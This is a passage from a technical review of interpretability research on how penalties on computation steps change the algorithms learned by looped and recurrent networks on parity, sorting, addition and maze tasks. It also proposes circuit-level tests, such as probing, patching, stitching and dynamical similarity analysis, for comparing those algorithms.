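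Training on gradually longer sequences did not make the models favour the plain scan. Li and colleagues had expected it to, because they thought parity might be less useful on short sequences. They trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 permutations, then 25, 50 and 100. Two learned the plain scan and three learned the parity-first method. All five were perfect on sequences of up to 25 permutations, but at the next stage only the two with the plain scan could extend their method to 50.

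Parity training worked by making a particular intermediate result useful. A ponder cost does not do this, and neither did the change in sequence length, so a ponder cost may influence the choice of algorithm less than parity training did. However, five runs are too few to establish this, and changing the length of the training sequences differs from penalizing steps.

### Sorting with one layer

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) studied a transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward part. The transformer received ten different numbers between 0 and 50 and wrote them out in sorted order, one at a time. Its attention layer had two heads, each computing its own weighted average of the earlier positions.

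Suppose the network is sorting the list 8, 3, 5 and has just written 3. A head attends most to 5, the smallest number in the list that is larger than 3, and copies it to the output. This resembles selection sort, which repeatedly picks the next smallest item. Each output takes one pass through the layer, so there are no spare steps for a ponder cost to remove.

The heads can share this work in several ways. In vocabulary-splitting, each head handles different ranges of numbers. In copy-suppression, one head copies numbers from the whole range while the other suppresses the copying. Surprisingly, the suppressing head slightly increases the model's confidence in the right answer. When Urdshals and Urdshals disabled it, accuracy did not change and the loss rose only slightly. In a third arrangement, one head does almost all the sorting and the other is practically switched off.

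Which arrangement appeared depended largely on the gaps between neighbouring numbers when each training list is sorted, both the average size of the gaps and how much they varied. The results below are for an average gap of about five.

| Variance of the gaps | Usual arrangement |
|---|---|
| 6.8 or less | One head sorts |
| 7.6 to 10.5 | Copy-suppression |
| 10.8 or more | Vocabulary-splitting |

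Smaller gaps also made the ranges in vocabulary-splitting narrower and increased their number. If both 12 and 13 are in the list, a head has to give clearly more attention to 12, and it can make the difference sharper when it covers a narrower range.

More training on lists with smaller gaps could turn vocabulary-splitting into copy-suppression, but more training on the original lists did not reverse the change. Adding a penalty to a trained network might therefore give a different result from training with the penalty from the start.

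The networks also became simpler without pressure to do so. At first, the two heads handled overlapping ranges. When they divided the ranges between them, a measure of the network's complexity fell, even in networks trained without weight decay. If a circuit becomes simpler during training with a ponder cost, the ponder cost may therefore not be the reason.

In the three main arrangements, the network still finds the next larger number and copies it, but different parts carry out these steps. A researcher who compared only the roles of individual heads could mistake this difference in the circuit for a change in the algorithm.

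### How often the algorithm changes by itself

None of these studies measured how often two runs learn different algorithms in general, and the rate depends on the task. GPT-2 on permutations is at one extreme. If the split of two against three reflects the true odds, two runs chosen at random would use different algorithms 48% of the time. Comparing one network trained with a ponder cost to one trained without it would then show different algorithms about half the time, even if the ponder cost had no effect.

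In Rangamani's recurrent networks, by contrast, only the number of frequencies changed between runs. The sorting networks also seem fairly stable. Urdshals and Urdshals tried three seeds for their main setting, and the ranges that the heads covered differed only slightly. They found that different seeds produced different arrangements of the heads on some other sets of lists, but they did not check this systematically.

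For addition in transformers, the effect of the seed is harder to isolate. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention across most of their runs, and often the width too, so the 34% of one-layer networks that used circles reflects changes in architecture as well as chance. Their results do show that architecture alone can strongly affect how likely a network is to learn each algorithm. Adding a halting unit also changes the architecture, so a network with one may learn a different algorithm even when the penalty is zero.

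## Reverse-engineered networks that loop or learn to halt

Ibrahimli and colleagues published the closest work to a circuit analysis of a network trained with a ponder cost. They trained looped transformers with PonderNet halting to add two numbers in decimal, then traced when each digit of the answer appeared inside the network.

### Addition with learned halting

The networks applied a single layer repeatedly and wrote the answer one digit at a time, with a separate stopping time for each digit. Ibrahimli and colleagues reversed the digits of every number, so that 23 + 18 = 41 became 32 + 81 = 14. This puts the units first, matching the order in which carries are calculated. The networks received no positional encodings, which usually give a transformer the position of each symbol, so they had to learn which digits belong together without them.

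There were three training ranges, with three seeds each. For one network from each range, the table shows the greatest length up to which average accuracy stayed above 99%. The last column is calculated with the earlier formula for PonderNet's KL term, with β = 0.01 throughout.

| Digits in training | Accurate up to | λp | Penalty per expected step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 13 digits | 0.5 | about 0.007 |
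| 1–20 | 34 digits | 0.25 | about 0.003 |
| 1–40 | 72 digits | 0.125 | about 0.001 |

Ponder time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the answer, and it kept growing on answers longer than any in training. To find out what the extra steps did, Ibrahimli and colleagues examined the state from which the network predicts each answer digit, after every step. If we plot the digits along one axis and the steps along the other, the activity lies on a diagonal. The units resolve first, the tens a little later, and so on. Four measurements agree on this diagonal:

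- A probe could tell which answer digit a state belonged to, but only around the step at which that digit was resolving.
- The network's own output layer, applied to the unfinished state, usually could not produce the right digit before the diagonal reached it. After that, the probability of the right digit rose sharply.
- The state for each digit changed most within the same narrow band of steps.
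- When the researchers shifted the curves for all the digits so that each started from the step at which its digit became readable, the curves followed a common pattern.

The shifted curves included the halting probability, which rose after the digit became readable. So the halting unit seems to respond to a finished digit rather than to a fixed number of steps.

This pattern is evidence against one procedure consistent with Graves's step counts, in which the network computes all the digit sums first and then passes carries along. In a random sum, about half the digits receive no carry, so under this procedure about half would be right before the diagonal reached them. The output layer's predictions did not show this, so the network could be using the procedure only if it stores its early sums in a form that the output layer can't decode.

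It is less clear that the network passes a carry from digit to digit, as people do on paper. A network that writes its answer one digit at a time can also read the digits it has already written. If a column adds 4 and 5 and its answer digit is 0, a carry must have come in, since 4 + 5 + 1 is 10, and another must go out. The network can therefore work out the carry into any digit from the previous column's two digits and its answer digit. It may need sequential steps to find the right column rather than to pass the carry, since the networks have no positional encodings. None of the four measurements tracks the carry, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

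Ibrahimli and colleagues had to train a separate probe for each step because a single probe for all steps did not work. The network evidently does not encode a digit's position in the same way throughout the computation. The researchers describe their evidence as observational because they did not alter the states to see whether the answers depended on the diagonal schedule.

### The comparison with a fixed network

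Ibrahimli and colleagues also trained a network that always took 40 steps instead of learning when to halt. It used the same data as the networks trained on up to 20 digits and learned those lengths well, but its accuracy on numbers of 21 to 30 digits stayed far below theirs.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the ponder cost, because the fixed network differed in three ways. It had no halting unit, so it could not take more steps on longer answers. Its training scored only the answer after step 40, not the answer at every possible stopping point. It also had no KL term, and so no ponder cost. The scoring alone could matter a great deal, since Popescu and colleagues changed how quickly a looped transformer reached its answers just by reweighting the loss at each step. No run set the penalty to zero while keeping the halting unit and the step-by-step scoring.

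The fixed network was also trained only once. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, runs on binary addition differed widely, so one unlucky seed could account for part of the gap.

The three training ranges can't be used to compare penalties either. From row to row of the table, the penalty falls and accuracy extends further beyond the training range, but the training lengths, the cap on steps and the batch size change too. Ponder time also depends on the stopping threshold, which is chosen after training. At test time the networks stopped once their accumulated stopping probability reached 0.2, and a higher threshold would have made them run longer.

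### Parity with one loop per bit

In *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026) analysed a network that learned to compute parity but not when to stop. It was trained to give the answer for a string of n bits after exactly n loops. The training strings had up to 21 bits, and the network solved every test string of 40 bits.

Their method estimates how much each training example influenced the network's answer to a test example by comparing the gradients of the two examples. If the gradients point the same way, a training step that lowers the loss on one example also lowers it on the other. In a looped network, the gradient of the shared weights is a sum with one term per loop, so the influence also splits into one part per loop. These parts show when in the computation the training example mattered.

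On the alternating string 0101…, the influence rose and fell with a period of four loops. The network's states also nearly repeated every four loops, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 between states four loops apart. Kaissis and colleagues sorted the states into four clusters and found that, after a short initial phase, the network moved through them in a nearly fixed cycle.

A serial scan would produce such a cycle.

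| Loop | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit read | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Running parity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first four columns are all different and the fifth repeats the first, so the four clusters could be the four combinations of the latest bit and the running parity. But a network that only counted its loops modulo 4 would also show this cycle and answer correctly, because the parity of an alternating string depends only on its length.

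Kaissis and colleagues then built a proxy circuit that replaces the network's output layer with a rule that finds the cluster nearest to the final state and looks up the parity assigned to that cluster. The proxy was right on all held-out alternating strings, including ones longer than any in training. On the ordinary 40-bit test strings, it was right about 93% of the time. A circuit that only counted loops would be right only about 50% of the time on those strings, because they all take 40 loops, so the clusters must also reflect the bits.

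Still, the proxy uses only the final state, and a network that answers correctly must have the parity in its final state whatever method it used. So on random strings, the test doesn't show that the state after loop 10 holds the parity of the first 10 bits. Swapping that state between two runs would be a more direct check. The training setup also favours a serial scan, since it allows one loop for each bit and doesn't reward finishing sooner.

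### Tighter loop budgets

Zhang and colleagues varied the pressure on the number of steps by fixing a budget of loops rather than adding a penalty. In their permutation networks, as in Ibrahimli's addition networks, a frontier between finished and unfinished positions moved along the sequence.

The speed of the frontier matched the budget closely. On permutations of four objects, networks with two loops per input advanced by 0.51 inputs per loop, and networks with one loop per two inputs advanced by 2.00. Across 23 models with budgets that differed by a factor of eight, speed was almost exactly proportional to the speed the budget required. Zhang and colleagues point out that they did not search for faster solutions that would have been just as easy to learn, so they can't say that training avoids them.

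A network that runs two loops per input, advancing half an input in each, therefore has no idle loops for a ponder cost to remove. The penalty could only make the network faster by changing the step function so that each loop advances a full input. This would restructure the computation by merging steps, even though the network started with twice as many loops as it needed.

Parity networks, by contrast, never went slower than about 1 to 1.5 bits per loop, however many loops they were allowed. Zhang and colleagues think this is because attention can combine several bits as easily as one, so a slower method would be no simpler. With 32 loops for 16 bits, such a network would finish between loops 11 and 16 and then idle. A light ponder cost could then remove only the idle loops.

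Zhang and colleagues also retrained finished networks under a new loop budget, which is the closest thing to adding a ponder cost after training. The tight budget grew with the logarithm of the sequence length and allowed about eight loops for 32 inputs.

| Task | Change of budget | Speed before | Speed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four objects | One loop per input to tight | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Four objects | Tight to one loop per input | 2.4 | 1.2 |
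| Five objects, even permutations | One loop per input to tight | 1.0 | 2.0 |

All four seeds in each row succeeded, but only 8 of 22 networks trained from random weights learned the five-object task with one loop per input. Starting from a working algorithm made it much easier to find a faster version, so a ponder cost might succeed if introduced late in training but fail if applied from the start.

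But a network with a loop budget gives wrong answers at the late positions if it runs out of loops. The task loss itself therefore trains it to speed up, though only enough to finish within the budget, whereas a ponder cost rewards speed without requiring it.

A network's failure to speed up would not prove that it cannot learn a faster algorithm, either. Networks trained on all 120 permutations of five objects failed under the standard curriculum, apparently because they could not simultaneously learn to combine two permutations and to chain the results. When Zhang and colleagues first trained them for longer on pairs, all ten runs succeeded.

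### Interventions on the frontier

The speed measurements are based on the loop after which each output stops changing. To test this criterion, Zhang and colleagues trained parity networks that received one new bit per loop and therefore had to work serially. As expected, the measured time rose by exactly one loop per bit.

They also used activation patching, replacing the state at one position after a chosen loop with the state from a different input and then letting the network run on. The patch caused errors only at later positions that the frontier had not yet reached, while positions it had already passed kept their answers. The boundary between the two groups moved at the same speed as the frontier, so the frontier is part of how the network computes and not merely the point at which answers become readable.

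Most of the tested networks kept the patched state at positions behind the frontier, but one, trained on even permutations of five objects, restored the original value within a loop. In such a network, patching can miss an intermediate result that the network normally uses, because the patched value may disappear before it affects the answer.

Another common test is to skip a loop and check whether the answer changes. Zhang and colleagues trained 64 looped transformers that all got perfect scores at the input lengths used in training but ranged from complete failure to complete success on longer inputs. In all 50 that solved enough longer inputs for the test, skipping one loop never made a correct answer wrong. These networks finish early and then stay in almost the same state, so skipping a loop makes no difference, whatever algorithm they ran before. To find out how a ponder cost changed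 an algorithm, researchers therefore have to look at the steps before the state settles.

Networks trained on tight budgets did not always settle on a stable answer. On sequences of 32 permutations of four objects, small networks got 69% of positions right after 8 loops and 97% after 16, but only 78% after 48. The additional loops first completed the unfinished positions and then made some of the finished ones wrong. Stopping at the right time can therefore affect accuracy even when there is no penalty for extra steps.

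Sharing one set of weights across loops also seems to affect which algorithm a network learns. Li and colleagues studied GPT-2 and Pythia models, in which each layer had its own weights, and found that information spread in the doubling pattern of an associative scan. The looped networks advanced at a steady pace, even when Zhang and colleagues gave them the positional information that an associative scan would need. An ordinary transformer is therefore a poor baseline for a looped one with a ponder cost, since the two may run different algorithms even without the penalty.

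### A modular-addition circuit inside a loop

*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail what happens within a single loop. The networks received linked equations modulo 23, such as a = 20, b = 2 and c = a + b, and had to find the value of every variable. A variable's depth is the number of rounds needed to find its value, so a and b have depth one and c has depth two.

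The trained network solves one more level of depth per loop. The network they took apart had two layers, and for an equation that adds three variables, it divides the work as follows:

1. Attention in the first layer copies the names of the three variables to the end of the equation.
2. Attention in the second layer uses those names to find where earlier equations computed the variables, and copies their values.
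3. The feed-forward part of the second layer adds the values modulo 23, using waves like those in the circle circuits for two numbers.

To identify the last stage, Altabaa and colleagues varied all three values from 0 to 22 and broke the feed-forward activity down into waves. The waves with the same frequency in all three values grew stronger as the signal passed through. Only these waves depend on the sum of the values, so they are the ones needed for addition.

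The network needed help to learn the level-by-level procedure. After every loop, training penalized errors in all variables that the procedure should have reached by then. The network also had to convert its state into discrete symbols and back between loops. With these aids and some training in correcting its own errors, it learned from problems with up to 32 variables and solved nearly all problems with 128. Recurrent networks trained only on the final answers failed on all but small problems, even within the training range.

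The checks set a minimum pace but no maximum, so solving two levels in one loop would have neither raised nor lowered the network's loss. Altabaa and colleagues set the number of loops in proportion to the depth of the problem, so the network did not have to learn when to stop. A ponder cost would reward speed, and the discrete states would make any merged steps easy to spot. However, the network might not be able to merge steps, because two layers leave little room to look up and add values twice in a single loop.

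### Where a stopping signal sits

A network can also learn to stop by producing an end symbol, without a halting unit or a penalty. In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) trained small recurrent networks to read eight symbols, copy them two, three or four times as instructed, and then output the end symbol. Each step outputs one symbol, so the task fixes the correct number of steps and the network can't finish correctly in fewer. The experiment does show how a network stores the information about when to stop.

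In the standard recurrent networks, the state tracks how many copies are left to make. A network with two copies left is in nearly the same state whether the instruction was for three copies or four. The distance between two such states averaged 16.5% of the distance between states one copy apart.

Dräger tested the countdown by editing it. He used one set of sequences to fit a transformation that turns a state with n copies left into one with n − 1 left. He then applied it to new sequences at the boundary between two copies and let the unchanged network continue.

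| Edit at the copy boundary | Stopped at the intended step | Whole output correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted transformation | 99.5% | 94.4% |
| Average change only | 82.9% | 72.8% |
| Transformation fitted to mismatched sequences | 45.6% | 0% |

The networks stopped one copy earlier and usually still copied the right symbols. The mismatched transformation destroyed the copied content, so the edit has to fit the sequence the state stores. The countdown and the content share a state, but the edit can change the countdown and preserve the content. Because every sequence had eight symbols, it is still unclear whether the network keeps separate counts of copies and positions or a single count of the remaining steps.

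Dräger also trained linear state space models, in which a fixed linear rule updates the state at every step. The state consists of 64 pairs of numbers. Each pair rotates, as a point in the plane, at its own rate from a starting angle set by the instruction. While the network is copying, the pairs' effects on the end symbol's score largely cancel out. Near the right stopping time, these effects reinforce one another, and the end symbol gets the highest score.

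When Dräger turned each hand's contribution by a different random angle, the networks stopped at the right step in less than 5% of cases, although they still copied almost every symbol correctly. When all the contributions were turned by the same angle, 27% to 32% of the stops were correct. Stopping correctly therefore depends on both the angles between the hands and their overall direction. Adding multiples of one fixed vector to the state could also set the number of copies to anything from one to five, although the networks had never been trained to make one or five.

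In both kinds of network, stopping time can change while the weights and the computation itself stay the same. A ponder cost that only shortened an algorithm would have a similar effect, except that training would change the weights of the halting unit or the signal it receives. The two mechanisms also show that very different internal signals can produce identical stopping behaviour.

Even networks with the same architecture did not always use the same signal. Dräger trained five more standard recurrent networks on one to six copies, and four learned the task. Two of these had the shared countdown at every count. In the other two, when many copies were left, the state still depended strongly on the original instruction.

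### Loops in language models

Larger looped models provide some evidence that late loops can become redundant. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) examined four looped language models and found that three quickly settled into a cycle, in which each layer produced almost the same state in every loop. The fourth, Ouro, kept drifting, and it is the only one that doesn't feed the original input back in at each loop. In most of the models, each loop repeated a sequence of stages similar to that of a comparable model without loops. Blayney and colleagues also varied how strongly the state carried over from one loop to the next in small models. Models with a weak carry-over kept these stages well beyond the number of loops used in training, while those with full carry-over drifted and made worse predictions. Once a model has settled, a ponder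 cost could cut the remaining loops with little effect on its answers. But Blayney and colleagues did not test a halting penalty, and one can't tell from a settled state how the model reached it.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained one architecture on one task at several ponder costs, including zero, and compared the algorithms inside the resulting networks. This holds for parity, modular arithmetic and sorting, and the related addition and permutation tasks. Graves, Banino and Popescu and their colleagues varied the ponder cost but measured only behaviour. Ibrahimli and colleagues analysed the internals of networks trained with a ponder cost but never varied it independently. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of loops without a ponder cost.

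*Architectural Proprioception in State Space Models* (2026) trained state space models with a penalty on energy use, which is similar to a ponder cost, and claims that they developed a halting signal without a separate halting unit. If so, pressure to save computation can add such a signal to a network's state. The claim covers only the halting signal, though, and a network could gain one while still solving the task exactly as before.

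Nobody seems to have patched an intermediate result from a network trained without a ponder cost into its counterpart trained with one, or checked whether both networks compute the same next result from the same intermediate result. Nor has anyone measured whether networks trained with different ponder costs differ more in their algorithms than networks trained with the same ponder cost but different seeds.

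## Circuit tests for a cheaper or a shortened algorithm

Suppose two networks have the same architecture and solve the same task equally well, but the one trained with a ponder cost takes fewer steps. Seven tests can help show whether that network has shortened the algorithm, merged some of its steps or replaced it with another. Any one test can mislead, so it matters which ones a researcher combines.

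### Ignoring the halting unit

The researcher can switch off both halting units, run both networks for the same number of steps and read out an answer after every step. This makes the unpenalised network answer earlier than it normally would and the penalised one run past its usual stopping point. Popescu and colleagues used this method to judge their networks separately from the stopping rules.

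If the penalty only shortened the algorithm, the two networks should hold the same quantities after every step and be equally accurate. The unpenalised network should already have its final answer at the step where the penalised one usually stops. In sorting, a penalised network may stop with the list slightly out of order, and it should then finish sorting if the researcher makes it continue. If the penalised network has merged steps, its state after step 1 should match a later state of the unpenalised network, perhaps the one after step 4. If it has replaced the algorithm, at least some of its states should match none of the unpenalised network's states.

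A mismatch after the usual stopping point is weak evidence that two networks use different algorithms, because training may never have corrected those later steps. The parity network of Kaissis and colleagues ran for two loops past the one scored in training, so those two loops could not affect the loss. A penalised network may likewise produce nonsense when run past its usual stopping point, even if every earlier step matches.

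States can also keep changing after the answer has settled. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues ran a recurrent maze-solving network for 3,000 steps and then tracked its state for another 400. On most mazes, the state kept alternating between two points, but the network still solved the mazes. If two identical networks were compared at opposite points, their states would look different. Comparing the quantities that the states represent is therefore safer than comparing the raw numbers.

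### Probing and patching intermediate results

Probes can identify those quantities. In *Inside the Loop*, the researchers gave networks the links of a 16-node cycle, and the networks had to follow them from a starting node for a given number of hops. After every layer, the researchers trained a separate linear probe for each hop to predict the node reached at that hop. They subtracted the accuracy of a control probe trained on shuffled labels from the probe's accuracy, and counted the node as readable once the difference reached 0.5.

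In a looped transformer that ran a block of four layers eight times, the nodes became readable in order, a few layers apart. A transformer with 32 separate layers also learned the task at a lower learning rate, but on four-hop questions, no node beyond the start was readable for the first 25 layers. All three intermediate nodes and the answer then became readable between layers 26 and 30. Both networks gave the right answers after 32 layers of computation, so comparing only their accuracy and depth would not have revealed this difference.

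If the ponder cost shortens the algorithm, both networks should produce the same sequence of readable results. If it merges steps, the network trained with the cost should produce the same sequence with gaps. If it replaces the algorithm, that network should produce a new result or a new order. The looped networks in *Inside the Loop* did something similar to merging even without a penalty, since the number of hops they covered per loop depended on how many loops they had.

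Scoring intermediate answers can change these patterns by itself. When the researchers also trained the 32-layer transformer to answer after layers 8, 16 and 24, its nodes became readable in order too, though at uneven intervals. PonderNet scores the answer at every step, so a researcher could mistake the effect of that scoring for that of the penalty.

Probes also find only what the researcher thinks to look for. On a cycle of 16 nodes, 12 hops forwards and 4 hops backwards lead to the same node, so a network might get there through nodes the researcher did not probe for. *Inside the Loop* checked that one of its looped networks walked forwards even when the way back was shorter. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent. In some of the permutation models that Li and colleagues studied, a linear probe could read the final arrangement but not its parity, although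 the arrangement determines the parity.

Activation patching shows whether the network uses what a probe finds. *Inside the Loop* copied part of the state after a chosen loop from one run into a second run, which had the same links but a different starting node, and then let the remaining loops finish. If the copied state holds the node reached so far, the second run should complete the first run's walk. The patches confirmed that the network uses its intermediate nodes to reach the answer. *Inside the Loop* also patched between runs with the same starting node but different links. If the network really walks, the second run should continue from the copied node along its own links, usually reaching a node that neither run would have reached alone.

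For parity, the most informative pair of strings differs in a single bit. Suppose the network receives the whole string at every step, as the network of Kaissis and colleagues does. The researcher runs it on the changed string for two steps, copies the state into a run on the original string, and lets that run finish. The answer flips if the network had already used the changed bit, and stays the same if it reads the original bit later. Repeating this for all 16 bits shows which ones the network had used by the time the state was copied. If the algorithm is merely shortened, the two networks should give the same set of bits after every step. If the penalised network has merged steps, each of its sets should appear in the other network at a later step.

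With only two answers, a patch that breaks the computation will still flip the answer about half the time. The result is convincing only if patches for bits the network has already used almost always flip the answer and patches for the other bits almost never do. Some networks also carry the unread bits in their state, so copying the whole state would bring along the changed bit whether or not the network had used it. In those networks, the researcher has to copy only part of the state, as Li and colleagues did.

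### Exchanging parts between the networks

A more demanding test is to let one network continue the other's computation. Researchers developed this method, called model stitching, mainly for image classifiers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes it with the formula

h = g(after j) ∘ T ∘ f(up to i)

The first network, f, runs up to layer i. A small trained translation T converts its state, and the second network, g, finishes the computation from just after its own layer j. The translation must be flexible enough to convert one network's encoding into the other's, but must not add computing power the two halves lack.

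In a looped network, steps take the place of layers. If the penalty only shortened the algorithm, one translation should connect the two networks at every step that both of them run. If it merged steps, the penalised network should be able to take over from the unpenalised one at, say, every fourth step. If it replaced the algorithm, a simple translation should fail in the middle of the computation, although it may still work once both networks have the answer.

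The researcher can also exchange the halting units, using the translation between the two networks' states. If the penalised network runs a merely shortened algorithm, its halting unit should make the unpenalised network stop earlier without losing accuracy. If the penalised network has merged steps, its halting unit may still detect a finished answer, but the unpenalised network will not produce that answer until the old, later step. Exchanging the step functions tests for merged steps directly. The researcher runs the unpenalised network for four steps, translates its state, applies the penalised step function once and translates back. If steps have been merged, the result should match the unpenalised network's own state after step 8.

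High accuracy after stitching does not prove that the joined layers have matching states. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small image classifiers could reach high accuracy when a state from a late layer of one network was passed into a much earlier layer of another. They suspect that the translation produces a different state from the one the second network normally has there, but one that leads to similar answers.

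On parity, the translation could produce the right answer by replacing the real input with a made-up one. Suppose a serial scan has processed 8 of 16 bits, its state still holds the other eight, and the researcher stitches that state into the start of a tree. The translation could write seven zeros, then the running parity as the eighth bit, then the eight unread bits. This string has the same parity as the real input, so the tree would give the right answer, but the researcher would learn nothing about how the tree handles the real input.

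*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares two ways of fitting the translation. One optimises the stitched network's task performance, and the other matches the second network's states directly. The paper argues for combining evidence about structure and function. Here, the researcher could fit the translation to the second network's states and only then check the answers. In the parity example, the translation would have to reproduce the tree's state on the real string, so it could not substitute a fabricated one.

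The exchange should also work in both directions. After step 3, a tree holds the parity of bits 1 to 8 and the parity of bits 9 to 16. A translation can discard the second and pass the first to a serial scan, which continues from bit 9. In the reverse direction, the scan has no parity of bits 9 to 16 to pass to the tree. A researcher who tried only the first direction might conclude that the tree was a faster version of the scan.

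### Longer and unfamiliar inputs

One test measures how the number of steps grows with input size, which requires no access to the network's internal states. If the ponder cost shortens the algorithm, the network should lose only idle steps. If it merges steps, linear growth should have a smaller slope. If it replaces the algorithm, the shape of the growth curve may change.

A researcher counting steps has to distinguish the expected number from the number the model actually runs, as *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) does. The two can differ if the model stops once its accumulated stopping probability reaches a threshold, as the addition networks of Ibrahimli and colleagues did. If the chance of stopping is 0.2 at every step, the expected number is 5, but the model runs 4 steps with a threshold of 0.5 and 11 with a threshold of 0.9.

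The halting unit may also collapse to a nearly fixed stopping time, as it often did in the PonderNet-style models of *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*. The step count then barely varies, whichever algorithm the network uses, so a parity network that scans serially could look like one that counts. The step at which the answer settles is a better measure, and Zhang and colleagues used it for their permutation networks.

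Errors on unfamiliar inputs can point more specifically to an algorithm, because algorithms often fail in characteristic ways. Earlier researchers had trained DT-Net, the maze network whose state keeps changing, on 9 × 9 mazes without loops. With 3,000 steps, it solved every loop-free test maze, up to 99 × 99. Knutson and colleagues suspected that it used dead-end filling. This algorithm blocks off every dead end, then any new ones this creates, until only the path from start to target remains. It fails in mazes with loops, because a loop has no dead end and so stays in the answer.

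Like dead-end filling, DT-Net left loops in its answers. Knutson and colleagues compared the two on 143,000 mazes of different sizes, with and without loops. Their outputs were identical on 98.8% of the mazes, including ones they got wrong. Few procedures would make the same mistakes, so this is much stronger evidence that DT-Net uses dead-end filling than high accuracy on ordinary mazes would be.

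But all the training mazes had also started at a dead end. When the start had several openings, DT-Net's accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling still works on such mazes. Knutson and colleagues found no pattern in these failures and concluded that the network had learned dead-end filling only approximately. If they had varied only maze size and the number of loops, the network would have seemed to match dead-end filling almost perfectly.

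Two networks that share an algorithm should make errors on the same inputs when both take the same number of steps. Similar error rates are not enough to show that they share one. Knutson and colleagues also used different methods to train DT-Net and another type of network on mazes with loops. Both coped about equally well with unfamiliar mazes, but the researchers could not confidently identify an algorithm in either. The training data seemed to matter more than the type of network, so two networks trained on the same data may have similar weaknesses without computing in the same way.

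### Comparing the dynamics as a whole

The tests so far need a list of candidate results, an exchange of parts or unusual inputs. Dynamical similarity analysis, or DSA, instead compares how the states of two networks change from step to step. Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, describe it in three stages:

1. Join each recorded state to a few neighbouring ones, so that one long list of numbers covers a short stretch of the run.
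2. Fit a matrix A that predicts the next list from the current one as well as possible.
3. Rotate or mirror one network's matrix until it is as close as possible to the other's.

The difference that remains is the distance between the networks,

d = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

where A₁ and A₂ are the two matrices and C ranges over all rotations and reflections. Behrad and colleagues speed this up by choosing the size of the matrices automatically and simplifying the search for C. That would help a study of ponder costs, which may have to compare hundreds of pairs of networks.

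A shortened algorithm should give a small distance over the steps that both networks run. If the penalised network has merged each group of four steps into one, the distance should be small only when the researcher compares its states with every fourth state of the unpenalised network. If it has replaced the algorithm, the distance should be large in both comparisons.

*Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) applied DSA to 90 small networks trained to tell whether three numbers add up to a multiple of 3. In some networks, the state moved around a circle, and each number shifted its position on the circle. In others, the state jumped between resting points arranged in a hexagon, a grid or a line. The networks differed in their settings as well as their seeds, but none had a ponder cost. A large distance between a penalised and an unpenalised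 network could therefore have many causes other than the penalty.

*Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) shows that neither a small nor a large DSA distance settles whether two systems compute in the same way. If one network is a copy of another, but with its states stretched more in some places than in others, the two follow the same rule. DSA may still place them far apart, because no rotation can undo the stretching. DSA may also find a rotation that makes different systems look alike.

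Short runs also leave few transitions once their states are joined. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) notes that the number of states to join needs tuning and has to be large enough to capture nonlinear behaviour. A run of four steps has only five states, including the first, so joining them in overlapping threes leaves three lists and two transitions between them.

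Parity is a particularly poor fit for the method. After the next random bit, a running parity is equally likely to be odd or even, whatever it was before, so a linear rule can't predict it from the current parity. Adding the next bit to the rule doesn't help, because a 1 turns odd into even and even into odd. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) uses a version of DSA that adds the input to the prediction and separates its effect from the network's own dynamics. That version is also linear, so it would miss the running parity unless the network's state already contained the right combination of parity and input.

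Another option is to compare fixed points, the states that a step function leaves unchanged, and how the network behaves near them. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) does this for recurrent networks. For parity, though, a scan, a tree and a count could all end at one fixed point for "odd" and another for "even", so the fixed points may not show which algorithm the network used.

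### The tests on 16-bit parity

The table gives the predictions for networks that run each of the four parity procedures exactly. It omits DSA for the reasons above. The patching predictions assume that the network receives the string again at every step, and the stitching predictions assume a translation that matches the second network's own states.

| Procedure | Answer reliable from | Readable after step 2 | Bits that flip the answer when patched after step 2 | Can take over from a serial scan after | Steps for 16 and 64 bits | Extra errors with very few or many ones |
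|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial scan | step 16 | parity of bits 1–2 | 1–2 | any step | 16 and 64 | no |
| Chunked scan | step 4 | parity of bits 1–8 | 1–8 | steps 4, 8, 12 and 16 | 4 and 16 | no |
| Pairwise tree | step 4 | four parities of 4 bits | all 16 | step 16 only | 4 and 6 | no |
| Counting | about step 1 | the answer | all 16 | step 16 only | about 1 for both | likely |

In principle, either test alone can distinguish the four procedures, because they differ both in their step counts at 16 and 64 bits and in the quantities a probe should find after step 2. But the step counts are informative only if the network still works at 64 bits, and a probe can't show that the network uses the quantities it detects.

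The smallest set of tests that avoids both problems is reading out the answer after every step and patching single bits after step 2. The readouts identify the serial scan, which first gives reliable answers at step 16, and counting, which does so at about step 1. They cannot distinguish the chunked scan from the tree, because both need four steps. The patches can, because after step 2 the chunked scan has used 8 bits and the tree has used all 16.

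These two tests distinguish the four procedures in the table but can't rule out a fifth, in which the network keeps a running count of the ones, processing four bits per step, and computes the count's parity only when it answers. This procedure would give the same results as a chunked scan on both tests. A probe for the number of ones among the first eight bits would distinguish the two, since a running parity doesn't contain that number.

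### Do merged steps make a new algorithm?

A chunked scan only skips some of the serial scan's results, so the two can naturally be described as one algorithm at two speeds. *Inside the Loop* similarly describes looped transformers as learning a program and spreading its steps over the available loops. On that view, the number of hops per loop is a matter of scheduling.

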